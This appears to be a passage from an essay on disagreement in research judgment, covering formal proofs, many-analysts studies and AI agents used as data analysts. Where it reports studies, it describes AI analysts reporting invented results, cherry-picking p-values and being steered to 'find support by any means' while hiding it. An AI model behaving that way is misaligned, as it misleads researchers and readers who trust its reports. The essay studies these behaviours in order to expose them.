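The evidence for the first claim is real but may become outdated. Ilin and Nugent found that their agent wrote poor definitions, but its main goal was code that compiled, and it had little reason to make its work usable in other people's projects. AI may be worse at definitions partly because a compiler can be used to reward finished proofs automatically, and no similar tool exists for useful definitions. Abilities in this area have also changed quickly. In May 2026 Meta announced formalizations of 26 textbooks that turned out to be full of errors, and by November outside experts were satisfied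 with Axiom's much more ambitious work. Doğan asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay weak at the rest of mathematics, and nobody has given a convincing reason.

Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, wants universities to reward what he calls motivated explanations. These show how somebody could have thought of an idea, and may begin with a wrong guess and then correct it. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, admits that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations", because human understanding has no exact definition. Whether an explanation works also depends on what the reader already knows.

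He does offer a practical test, which is whether the reader can see where each new idea came from. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests a measure that a computer could calculate, the length of a proof when it can draw on a shared library. Suppose a proof repeats the same 200-line argument ten times. Moving that argument into a lemma and citing it each time cuts 2,000 lines to about 210, and Lean can confirm that the shorter version still proves the theorem. Readers would probably prefer it. But length is another proxy. When Ilin and Nugent's agents shortened their code, they removed real repetition without fixing the definitions.

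Even the claim that a formal proof keeps the ideas of the original is hard to certify. A Lean proof can reach the right theorem by a different route from the paper's, as happened with OpenAI's four-sphere papers. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, point out that a judge has to decide whether the code follows the original reasoning, and they know of no reliable automatic check for this. A mathematician who wanted a formal record of Wiles's ideas would therefore have to compare the formal proof with Wiles's own, or trust someone who had done so.

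People can also come to trust a definition by using it. Lean can prove that a new definition agrees with an old one or has a particular list of properties, and library maintainers can count how often other people's theorems refer to it. Bessis's definitions passed this kind of test when they became part of a 700-page book on the subject, but that took years. Library maintainers cannot always wait that long, because each theorem that uses a definition makes it harder to replace. The sphere-packing team could throw away its AI-generated code because nobody had built on it yet. The difficulty of replacing definitions is one reason Avigad and colleagues think a bad formalization of known mathematics is worse than none.

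## Why do analysts given the same data reach different conclusions?

Analysts given the same data often cannot agree on the result, whereas mathematicians can agree that a theorem is true even when they disagree about its worth. To get an answer, analysts have to decide which records to leave out, which other influences to adjust for and which statistical model to fit, and two careful people may decide differently.

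A many-analysts study measures how much analysts' decisions affect their results. The organizers give independent teams the same data and the same question, then compare their answers. Results can change by chance when researchers repeat an experiment on new subjects, but here every team has the same records, so disagreement comes from how the teams analyzed them.

### Red cards and skin tone

In the best-known example, *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Referees often have to guess whether a foul was deliberate, which leaves room for prejudice.

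A sports-statistics company supplied data on 2,053 men who played in the top divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in 2012–13, and on the 3,147 referees they had met during their careers. Each of the 146,028 rows covered one player and one referee, and listed how many matches they had shared and how many red cards the referee had given the player. For the 1,586 players with photographs, two people who did not know the research question rated skin tone on a five-point scale.

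Each team first worked alone. The teams then commented on descriptions of one another's methods, without seeing the results, and could revise their own analyses. They knew their work would be public and did not need a striking result to get it published. The spread in their answers is therefore not due to "p-hacking", in which researchers try many analyses and report one that gives the result they want. Silberzahn and colleagues add that making the teams register their plans in advance would not have removed the spread.

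The organizers converted the results to odds ratios. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio here is the odds of a red card for players with the darkest skin divided by the odds for players with the lightest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The teams' estimates ran from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, nine found no significant effect, and none found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Had one randomly chosen team done the study alone, there would have been a 69% chance of it reporting that darker players get more red cards.

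The full range overstates the disagreement because the two highest estimates, 2.88 and 2.93, were very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the higher one ran from 0.11 to 78.66. The other 27 estimates lie between 0.89 and 1.71, a range that still runs from no bias to substantial bias. The organizers could not trace this spread to weak analysts. Teams with more statistical expertise disagreed about as much as the others. Analyses that other participants rated highly varied as much as those they rated poorly, and team leaders' prior beliefs did not predict their teams' results.

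### Two teams' choices, step by step

Two of the 29 analyses show where such differences come from.

| | Team 8 | Team 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Covariates, besides number of matches | None | Six |
| Model | Negative binomial regression | Logistic regression |
| Rows that share a player or referee | Treated as independent | Clustered standard errors |
| Odds ratio | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.17 to 1.65 | 0.88 to 1.43 |

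Team 8 found a significant effect and Team 31 did not. If players with the lightest skin received 4 red cards per 1,000 matches, Team 8's ratio of 1.39 would imply about 5.6 for players with the darkest skin, and Team 31's ratio of 1.12 would imply about 4.5. Both teams used the same sample, so the gap between their ratios reflects their choices. Their confidence intervals overlap, but this doesn't show that the teams agree, because a confidence interval mainly describes how much an estimate might change with a fresh sample.

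The first choice is which covariates to adjust for, meaning other variables such as a player's position or height. As an invented example, suppose defenders get 6 red cards per 1,000 matches and forwards get 3, whatever their skin tone, and that dark-skinned players spend two thirds of their matches in defence and the rest as forwards, while light-skinned players spend one third in defence. Dark-skinned players then average 5 red cards per 1,000 matches and light-skinned players 4, so the ratio is 1.25 before adjusting for position and 1 afterwards.

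Both figures are correct, but they estimate different things. An estimand is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. The answer is 1.25 if the estimand is the overall difference in red cards, and 1 if it is the difference between players in the same position. A proof could show that Team 31's code adjusts for the six covariates in its written description, but not that those six were the right ones or that Team 8 was wrong to use none.

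The teams also chose different models, including negative binomial regression, which models the number of red cards, and logistic regression, which models the odds that a card is given at all. This difference alone probably mattered little, because players receive a red card in fewer than one match in 200, and for rare events a ratio of rates is almost the same as a ratio of odds. One could prove that each program finds the coefficients that best fit the data by the model's own standard, and that the estimates approach the true values as the data grow if the model's assumptions hold. But a mathematical proof can't establish that red cards follow those assumptions, because that depends on facts about football.

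Analysts must also choose the unit of analysis, or what counts as one separate piece of evidence. Each player appears in one row for every referee he has met, so an analyst who treats the rows as independent counts a hot-tempered player's temper as evidence repeatedly. Clustered standard errors allow for this by grouping related rows, which usually widens the interval without moving the estimate. Team 31's interval is about 40% wider than Team 8's on the logarithmic scale statisticians use for such ratios, although its covariates may also have contributed. A proof could confirm that the code applies the clustering formula correctly, but someone still has to decide whether to group the rows by player, by referee or by both.

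Neither team's calculation can settle whether the ratio reflects referee bias. Dark-skinned players might commit more or fewer serious fouls than light-skinned players, and the data do not include fouls. According to the project's preprint, *Many Analysts, One Dataset*, the organizers warned volunteers that the data offered no opportunity to identify causal relations. By the end, 78% of the analysts agreed that the relationship was positive and its cause unknown. On average, they slightly disagreed that referee bias was the likely cause.

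### A correct calculation of the wrong quantity

Gordon-McKeon's *Crowdstorming Project*, one participant's notebook from July 2014, contains a more extreme example. Its model let the effect of skin tone vary with the player's position, goals and yellow cards, and with two measures of racial bias in the referee's home country. The model's estimated ratio for skin tone was 8.24, which seems to mean that the darkest-skinned players get eight times as many red cards.

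In a model of this kind, that number applies only when all the other variables are zero. It describes a defender with no goals and no yellow cards, playing under a referee whose country scores zero on both measures of bias. The first row of the data has a referee from Greece, which scored 32.6 and 39.6. For the same defender under that referee, the model's coefficients give

2.108 − 0.0547 × 32.6 + 0.0039 × 39.6 ≈ 0.48,

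and since this is the logarithm of the ratio, the ratio itself is about 1.6.

Gordon-McKeon noted the restriction and put little trust in the result, because its interval ran from about 0.4 to 164. The published estimates do not include 8.24, but a proof assistant could have certified it as the correct value of that coefficient. The notebook also contains a slip that a formal check might have caught. The code labels right wingers "Offence" and other attackers "Offense", so the program treated them as separate groups, which the written plan did not call for.

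### Brain scans, immigration, share trading and blue tits

One study of football could be a fluke, but researchers have since found similar disagreement in several other fields.

In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans, taken while people decided whether to accept gambles, and asked them to test nine hypotheses about which regions were active. No two teams processed the scans the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result, and for three others almost none did. For the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did, so a reader's impression would have depended on which team had published. Teams sometimes reached opposite conclusions from very similar intermediate maps of brain activity, so some of the disagreement arose late in the analysis, when they decided whether a map supported a hypothesis.

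Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams study whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) cites the study as a case in which teams produced substantially different estimates from one question. About a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, about a sixth were significantly positive, and the rest were neither. The organizers recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but these decisions explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates. This makes it hard to resolve such disputes by listing the analysts' choices, because many of the important ones were too small or too tangled together for the organizers to isolate.

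In finance, Albert Menkveld and colleagues (2024) had 164 teams test the same hypotheses on the same trading records. They called the variation between teams' results a "nonstandard error", by analogy with the standard error, which measures uncertainty due to sampling. The variation was sizable, and the participants underestimated it. It shrank after the teams received feedback from reviewers, so feedback can bring analysts closer to agreement. Closer agreement does not guarantee a better answer, since a group can converge on a mistake.

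Elliot Gould and colleagues ran the largest such study in ecology, with 174 teams and two datasets. In one dataset, the teams found on average that blue tit chicks grow less when they have more siblings, but individual estimates ranged from strong effects to none, and a few pointed the other way. In the other, the average effect of grass cover on the number of eucalyptus seedlings was close to zero, but about a third of the estimates were statistically significant in one direction or the other. The blue tit result is more reassuring because a reader who saw all the analyses would still learn which way the effect probably goes.

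Organizers may have chosen topics on which experts were already likely to disagree. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in April 2026, addressed this concern by drawing a random sample of 100 papers from 2009 to 2018. For one claim in each paper, at least five researchers independently reanalysed the original data, and other experts assessed whether their methods were appropriate. Nearly 500 analysts took part and frequently reached different conclusions, according to the Max Planck Society's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* (2026). The disagreement is evidently not limited to topics chosen for being contentious.

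### Did the teams answer the same question?

The sociologists Auspurg and Bruederl (2024) explain in *Toward a more credible assessment of the credibility of science* that these studies rest on the idea that the more the results vary, the more uncertain the answer is. They had argued in 2021 that this idea fails for the red-card study because the teams were answering different questions.

They identified four readings of the organizers' question in the teams' reports. Some teams simply compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players got red cards. Most tried to isolate discrimination, meaning any difference in treatment that remains after accounting for legitimate reasons. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and a few tried unusual methods to add variety to the crowd's results. As the example of defenders and forwards shows, two of these questions can have different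 correct answers.

Many reports were too unclear to classify, so the two sociologists did not measure how much of the spread came from the different readings. Instead they took the question about discrimination and worked out which analyses would be reasonable for it. They then ran every combination:

- age, height and weight, each left out, included as a straight-line effect or included as a curve (3 × 3 × 3);
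- position, left out or coded in 5 or 12 categories (× 3);
- club or league country, with neither, only the club or only the country (× 3);
- share of matches won, left out or included (× 2).

This gave 486 models. Their median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, and every estimate was above 1. The standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the 29 teams.

Comparing 0.45 with 0.06 exaggerates how much disagreement fixing the question removes. Most of the 0.45 comes from the two imprecise estimates near 3, and without them the teams' standard deviation is about 0.18. The two sociologists also found a standard deviation of 0.10 among the ten teams that had clearly studied discrimination. Fixing the question therefore still seems to remove a good part of the disagreement between real teams. The 486 models were also more alike than the work of separate teams would be. All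 of them used logistic regression on data that one pair of researchers had prepared, so they could not differ in data cleaning or coding errors.

Other evidence supports part of the objection. In a follow-up to the red-card study, more than 40 analysts examined how gender and status affect intellectual debates. They had to choose their own measure of status, such as citations, job rank or university prestige. Silberzahn and colleagues report that the results were even more scattered, with some analysts finding significant effects in opposite directions for the same hypothesis. Analysts disagreed more on the looser question, although the two projects also differed in subject and data.

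Nick Huntington-Klein and colleagues tested how tighter instructions affect disagreement among analysts. They asked 146 teams of economists to estimate how a US immigration programme had affected full-time employment, and each team did the task three times. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points. In the second round, the organizers prescribed the research design, including who should be compared with whom. The span rose to 4.0 points, largely because many teams did not follow the instructions exactly. In the third round, the organizers also supplied cleaned data, and the span fell to 2.4 points.

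These results suggest that vague questions are only part of the problem. Telling teams what to do brought their answers closer together only after someone else had prepared the data, and even then much of the spread remained. The results also suggest a use for formal methods, because a checker could test whether a program follows the prescribed design if the organizers wrote that design as a formal specification. Such a check would have caught many of the second round's departures from the instructions. The quality of the design would still depend on the organizers' judgment, and any mistake in the design would affect every team.

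Bertran and colleagues likewise fixed the estimand in advance for AI analysts, whose estimates still varied widely.

### Multiverse analysis

The 486 models came from a multiverse analysis, in which a researcher runs every defensible version of an analysis and reports the spread of results instead of picking one. Silberzahn and colleagues recommend this method to researchers who cannot recruit many analysts. It takes far fewer resources than a many-analysts study, and it can show which choices matter. In the red-card data, the most influential choice was whether to adjust for a player's club. Adjusting for it lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12 on average.

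A proof could confirm that the program ran all 486 combinations and that their median was 1.28, but not that these were all the defensible analyses and no others. Experts disagree about which analyses are defensible.

The dispute over clubs arose during the original project. The data gave each player's club and league only at the time of collection, although the red cards came from a whole career. The leader of Team 10 noticed that adjusting for club and league might explain why some teams had found no significant effect. The organizers asked the ten teams that had made this adjustment to rerun their analyses without it, but let each team decide which version to submit. One analyst, D. Molden, strongly disagreed. He considered the adjustment a major mistake rather than a defensible choice, because 150 to 200 players per league moved every year. The multiverse analysis included the club variable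 as a precaution, although its designers also had doubts about it.

Six of the 29 teams had adjusted for the number of goals a player scored, but the reanalysis left that variable out of all 486 models. A player who is sent off cannot score for the rest of the match and also misses at least the next one, so red cards reduce goals, and adjusting for a consequence of the outcome can distort the estimate. This argument is persuasive, but it relies on knowledge of football that the data alone would not have provided. A multiverse built by those six teams would have included models that the reanalysis excluded.

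The summary also depends on how the researcher writes the list of options. About 68% of the 486 models gave a statistically significant result, but this doesn't mean there is a 68% chance that the effect is real. Two thirds of the models adjust for position only because the list has two ways of coding it and one way of leaving it out. Adding a third coding would raise that share to three quarters and could change the 68% without any new evidence about referees.

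Longer lists do not solve the problem. Twenty yes-or-no choices produce more than a million analyses, and Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* that the output of a multiverse quickly becomes too large for people to review. A researcher who wants a particular answer can also add versions that favour it and defend each one afterwards. Bertran and colleagues call it a persistent challenge to define "reasonable" analyses without such after-the-fact justification.

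A multiverse also cannot include variables that nobody recorded. The red-card data do not show how many minutes each man played or how many fouls he committed. The two sociologists calculated that a missing factor with a correlation of 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make their result statistically insignificant, and they thought it fairly likely that such factors exist. Even if all 486 models showed that darker players get more red cards, it could therefore still be wrong to attribute the difference to referees. To find out, researchers would need better records of what the players did on the pitch.

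## Do AI analysts agree more than human ones?

A many-analysts study can take months to organize, so researchers seldom run one. In 2026 several groups replaced the human teams with AI agents, which write analysis code, run it and report the results without help. Agents built on the same model often disagree despite their shared training, even when their methods pass review, and changing their instructions can reverse their conclusions.

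### Three datasets and five personas

Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts three datasets, each with one hypothesis to test. The first was the red-card data. The second came from a randomized trial of AI-assisted programming, and the hypothesis was that AI help makes programmers slower. The third was a long series of American election surveys, and the hypothesis was that people who watch more national television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. The researchers wanted at least one question whose answer the models were unlikely to have learned in training. In trial runs on the red-card data, the analysts often stated the published conclusion before looking at the data.

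The analysts ran on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The researchers fixed the estimand in advance. Each analyst cleaned the data, chose covariates and a statistical model, and stated whether the hypothesis was supported. The researchers also varied the persona, the attitude the prompt told the analyst to take.

| Persona | Instruction | Runs that failed the audit |
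|---|---|---|
| Negative | Expect to disconfirm the hypothesis | 21% |
| Standard | Be rigorous and transparent | 23% |
| Positive | Expect confirmation, but use sound methods | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Find support by any means and don't mention this in the report | 57% |

The auditor was a separate instance of Sonnet 4.5, instructed to act as a critical journal reviewer. It read the whole transcript of each run, including the code and its output, scored the method on a list of criteria and gave an overall verdict. The researchers discarded runs with major problems or missing results. Auditing the transcripts as well as the reports was important because, in early tests, some analysts that could not open the data files had confidently reported invented results. Two of the researchers checked a sample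 of the audits by hand and found no major disagreements.

Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest failure rate, at 18%, and Qwen3 Coder the highest, at 48%. Most of the Qwen failures were basic, such as cut-off reports or misidentified variables.

The runs that passed still disagreed. Different runs reached opposite verdicts in all three datasets, and estimates in the election data ranged from negative to positive. The analysts' verdicts also depended on the persona they were given. The share of passing runs that supported the hypothesis differed between the Negative and Strong confirmation-seeking personas by 34 percentage points in the election data and 66 points in the programming trial. These differences came from ordinary-looking choices. Confirmation-seeking analysts removed outliers more often in the programming trial, and sceptical analysts in the red-card data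 more often clustered their standard errors by player, which is the more cautious choice.

One of the two personas was told to find support no matter what, so the 66-point gap measures how far someone can deliberately push an AI, not how much analysts disagree in normal use. The audit rejected more than half of the runs with those instructions, but 43% passed.

### Variation without steering

AI analysts also vary when nobody steers them. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models use twelve years of government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick to estimate how a department's reappointment rate changes with its number of appointments. They ran each combination of model, prompt style and temperature ten times, for 480 attempts in total. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, and at zero the model should always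 pick the most likely word.

The estimated slopes differed in size and sign, and some runs at temperature zero still led to different conclusions. Most of the differences arose during data preparation, for example in how the code sorted records or handled missing department names. The conclusions varied less than the slopes, since most runs agreed with a human analyst that there was no significant relationship. These models wrote their code without seeing its output, and an agent that can inspect its output might avoid some of the differences.

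For *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading records for a large American investment fund and asked for six yearly trends, including the trend in trading volume. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points a year, nearly all of it because some agents measured volume in dollars and others in shares. Among agents that made the same choice, that range was at most 0.25 points. If a fund's price rises, the dollar value of trading can grow while the number of shares traded falls, so the two groups were estimating different quantities. Specifying the quantity to estimate would have removed this disagreement, but Bertran and colleagues' analysts disagreed even when it was specified.

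The agents mostly disagreed over choices that also divide human analysts, but they tried a narrower range of approaches and left out some that human finance teams had used. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* compares AI and human analysts more directly, using the red-card question. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score the 29 human reports from 0 for a strong "no" to 100 for a strong "yes". The researchers also ran OpenAI's Codex agent 100 times on the same data and had it score its own conclusions. By this measure, 76% of the human analyses and 86% of the agent's were rated as a "yes". The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly. The comparison is rough because people scored the human reports and the agent scored its own, but it suggests that AI analysts agree slightly more than people do on this question.

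Rewolinski and colleagues also tested the agent on eleven datasets after shuffling every column separately, which destroys any relationship between the variables. The agent should have found nothing, but it sometimes reported a strong relationship. In some cases it misunderstood statistical significance, and in others it tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. When asked how stable its conclusion was, an agent gave answers that were only weakly related to how often repeated runs gave a higher score.

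### Two experiments on immigration

Two groups used the question from Breznau's human study, whether immigration reduces support for social policies, and reached conflicting results about steering.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, told some Claude Code agents that they held pro-immigration views and others that they held anti-immigration ones. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, with access to its earlier results, and then chose one of the 100 to report. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 0.028 on average in their estimates of how a one-point rise in the immigrant share changes support for welfare. The agents differed by 0.020, or 72% as much. When the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection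 with attitudes, the agents still differed by 0.008.

The agents' logs show that the two groups got nearly identical results in the first round. The results diverged as the agents decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents got much the same negative estimate from a simple model. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the estimate and adjusted for them. That adjustment is standard practice, and a reader of the final report could not tell that the agent had made it after seeing an unwelcome result.

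Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, found almost no effect of this kind. They ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each with a neutral prompt, and again with a prompt saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies. Both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. The agents' estimates were also broadly similar to those of human teams.

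A third prompt instructed the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis. With this prompt, the number of Claude Code runs that ended in a verdict of support rose from 2 of 20 to 18, although the estimates barely changed. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Alizadeh and colleagues traced much of Claude Code's shift to missing decision rules. Its plans included an explicit rule, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six estimates were negative and significant, in 11 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt but only 8 with the third. Of the 12 third-prompt runs without a rule, at least 10 ended in a verdict of support.

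Such a rule is a formal specification, so a program could check whether a verdict follows from the estimates. If the researcher had fixed the rule in advance, this check would have blocked many of the changed verdicts.

Stated beliefs mattered in Miao and colleagues' experiment but not in Alizadeh and colleagues', and differences in the task seem a better explanation than differences in the models. Alizadeh and colleagues used newer models, but Miao and colleagues got similar gaps with Codex, so the effect was not peculiar to Claude. Alizadeh and colleagues' agents wrote a plan before they began, which left less room to react to unwelcome results. The researchers then averaged all the estimates from each run, so their figure would not show whether an agent had favoured one of them. Miao and colleagues' agents adjusted their approach after every round and had to pick a single result. Miao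 and colleagues also compared two opposing views, which is a stronger contrast than Alizadeh and colleagues' comparison of one view with a neutral prompt. Neither group varied these features one at a time, so it is not known how much each contributed. The model did affect how agents responded to an instruction to favour the hypothesis, since the same instruction changed most of Claude Code's verdicts and few of Codex's.

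### What a reviewer can see

Miao and colleagues had an AI reviewer look for major errors in all 160 reports from their experiments on immigration and three other topics. It passed 86% of them, at similar rates for opposing personas. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics or a related field judged each of 40 reports without knowing that an AI had written them, and at least two of the three passed 78%. These human reviewers often disagreed, with agreement of 0.30 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Calling a report "sound" therefore means only that most reviewers found no serious mistake, which is much weaker than a proof of correctness.

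These reviewers read a summary of one analysis, about as detailed as a published paper, and did not see the other 99. They could judge whether the method was acceptable but not whether the agent had picked it for its result. Reading the full transcript, as Bertran and colleagues' auditor did, makes a search for favourable results easier to spot, but the auditor's judgment may be poor. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, assessing whether social science research can be reproduced. Teams led by AI did worse than people with AI assistance, who did no better than people alone.

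### Decisions missing from the list

To find out why analyses differ, researchers usually list decisions, such as which covariates to include, and record what each analyst chose. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, tested how much such a list can miss. They took 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses, all by Sonnet 4.5, and 19 from the original human teams. Without starting from a list, AI models extracted every analytic decision from the code and grouped the alternatives.

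This produced 317 decision points, most of which came up in only a few analyses. Of the most common ones, 60% had no counterpart in the list that Bertran and colleagues used, including several that came up in more than half of the analyses. The missing decisions included searching through specifications in code that the analyst did not submit, and switching off all the software's warnings. The written reports also left out many decisions. The AI reports mentioned about 64% of the decisions in the code, and the human reports about 53%.

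The total of 317 decision points is uncertain, because Balaji and colleagues got between 281 and 317 when they repeated the grouping step on identical input. But all 40 decision points that more than ten analyses had reached appeared again when they repeated the whole process. The missing decisions are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the grouping, and a multiverse analysis built from a fixed list may understate how much the results could vary.

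### Agreement among copies

If 100 human teams worked separately and all reached the same conclusion, that would be impressive. The same result from 100 copies of one model is much weaker evidence, because the copies can share a mistake. Suppose each analyst's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two analysts have correlation ρ. The average of n analyses then has an error variance of

σ² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

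If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and 100 analysts reduce the variance to 0.01σ². If ρ is 0.5, they reduce it only to 0.505σ², slightly more than the 0.5σ² that two independent analysts would give. Adding more analysts barely helps, because the variance cannot fall below ρσ².

Nobody has measured ρ for these agents, but they clearly share habits. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code usually put both the number of immigrants in a country and the rate of new arrivals into the same statistical model for its main analysis. None of the 342 models they sampled from human teams did this for its main result. Using AI models from several companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped. On a 0-to-1 measure of shared methodological choices, Claude Code and Codex typically scored 0.55 with each other, compared with 0.38 and 0.45 with people.

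Agents can also converge by copying. Gao and Xiao had AI reviewers comment on each agent's report, but the spread of estimates hardly changed after the agents revised their work. When the researchers then showed the agents the five highest-rated reports, the spread collapsed. They attribute this largely to imitation rather than better analysis. Someone who saw only the final estimates could easily mistake the agreement for independent confirmation.

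### The price of an analysis

Each of Miao and colleagues' runs took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. If one run in ten supports a claim, somebody who spends about $34 on 20 independent runs has an 88% chance of getting at least one that supports it. They can then publish that run without mentioning the other 19. People could always search for a favourable analysis, but doing so used to take weeks of skilled work.

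The low cost of AI analysts also helps honest researchers and their critics. Gao and Xiao's 150 agents cost $1,558, whereas the human study that inspired the experiment took about 27 years of combined work. Gao and Xiao then built a system to test published papers. One agent lists the possible analytic choices, a second rejects invalid ones before seeing any results, a third runs the remaining combinations, and a fourth checks the code. The two researchers applied the system to ten papers from a management journal for tens of dollars each. It reproduced every paper's original estimates, but some conclusions held up much better than others. In two papers, no valid version of the analysis gave a significant result in the published direction.

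Miao and colleagues suggest reporting how unusual a result is among the analyses that someone could have run. Their m-value is

m = 2 · min(share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one, share at or above it).

If 2% of acceptable analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.04. The researchers built a collection of 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question for about $100. If human teams had drawn their analyses at random from this collection, about 5% of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, and among statistically significant results, 40% did. The researchers read this as a sign of selective reporting.

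But a small m-value shows only that a result is rare, and the best analysis may be rare too. If most agents adjusted for a variable that they should have left out, the results from the few that left it out would look extreme. The m-value also depends on which agents, personas and prompts produced the collection, and on who decides which analyses are acceptable.

The same problem affects lists that an AI writes. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) tested directional claims in 306 papers, which would hardly be practical with human teams. The researchers ran the analysis once per paper, with a single AI rating the options, and acknowledge that they don't know how much the list of choices or the outcomes would change if different agents repeated the work. Publishing the full spread of results is still better than publishing one, if readers can also see how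 the researchers chose what to include.

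## How well can experts tell which research is worth doing?

In the data analysis experiments, the organizers chose the question for the analysts. In ordinary research, scientists choose their own questions, and funding agencies and conferences choose among the resulting proposals and papers. These choices leave records, so researchers can measure how often experts agree and whether the work they favour turns out better.

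### What researchers say they look for

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave some of the best-known advice on choosing problems in a 1986 talk called "You and Your Research". He used to ask colleagues at lunch what the important problems in their field were, and later why they weren't working on them. He considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable way to attack it, so he excluded time travel and antigravity, even though solving them would have great consequences.

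In *How To Choose a Good Scientific Problem*, the biologist Alon (2009) rates problems separately on feasibility, measured for example by the expected time to finish, and on interest, the expected gain in knowledge. A scientist can discard any problem that is both harder and less interesting than another. Suppose three projects score 8, 5 and 4 out of 10 for feasibility and 3, 6 and 5 for interest. The third can be discarded because the second is both easier and more interesting. The choice between the other two depends on the scientist. A new graduate student needs an easy problem to gain confidence, while the head of a new laboratory may want a grand challenge that will occupy students for ten years.

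Alon thinks a problem's interest is subjective and suggests asking which problem you would work on if you were the only person on earth. Feasibility is hard to estimate, since projects that seem to need months typically take years. New members of Alon's laboratory are therefore not allowed to commit to a problem during their first three months.

Hamming, Alon and Polanyi all drew on experience. Polanyi wrote that scientists recognize good problems fairly reliably, and studies of conference and grant review test that claim.

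### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In 2014 its organizers sent a random tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. The organizers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on 882 papers without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports disagreement on 203 of them, or 23%. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

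The overall disagreement rate of 23% is lower than the rate for accepted papers, because committees that reject most submissions will often agree on a rejection. When one committee in 2021 accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time. The organizers also calculated how the results would change under stricter and looser standards.

| Papers accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Same share if both chose at random |
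|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 96.9% |
| All except borderline acceptances | 16.0% | 63.2% | 84.0% |
| The actual standard | 22.7% | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Borderline rejections as well | 34.4% | 42.7% | 65.6% |

The two committees agreed much more often than chance would predict when applying the actual standard, but barely more often when picking the very best papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

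The organizers later showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 disputed papers. Leaders called the paper a borderline case with no real disagreement in 48% of responses, stood by their original decision in 45%, and preferred the other committee's decision in only 7%. Some splits arose because one committee had found a serious flaw that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof. Formal verification could prevent splits over whether a proof is correct, but not over merit. Even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about the order roughly a third of the time.

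### Grant proposals and range restriction

Grant reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) imitated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The 43 reviewers rated 25 real applications and showed no agreement about their quality. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed.

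Discussion among reviewers can make grant review look more reliable than it is. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, Carnes and Pier (2017) put agreement among individual reviewers at 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After panels discussed the applications, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Each panel had reached its own consensus, so anyone who observed just one would have thought the process fairly reliable.

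However, all 25 of Pier and colleagues' applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and this alone lowers measured agreement. The reliability of a single review is

V / (V + N),

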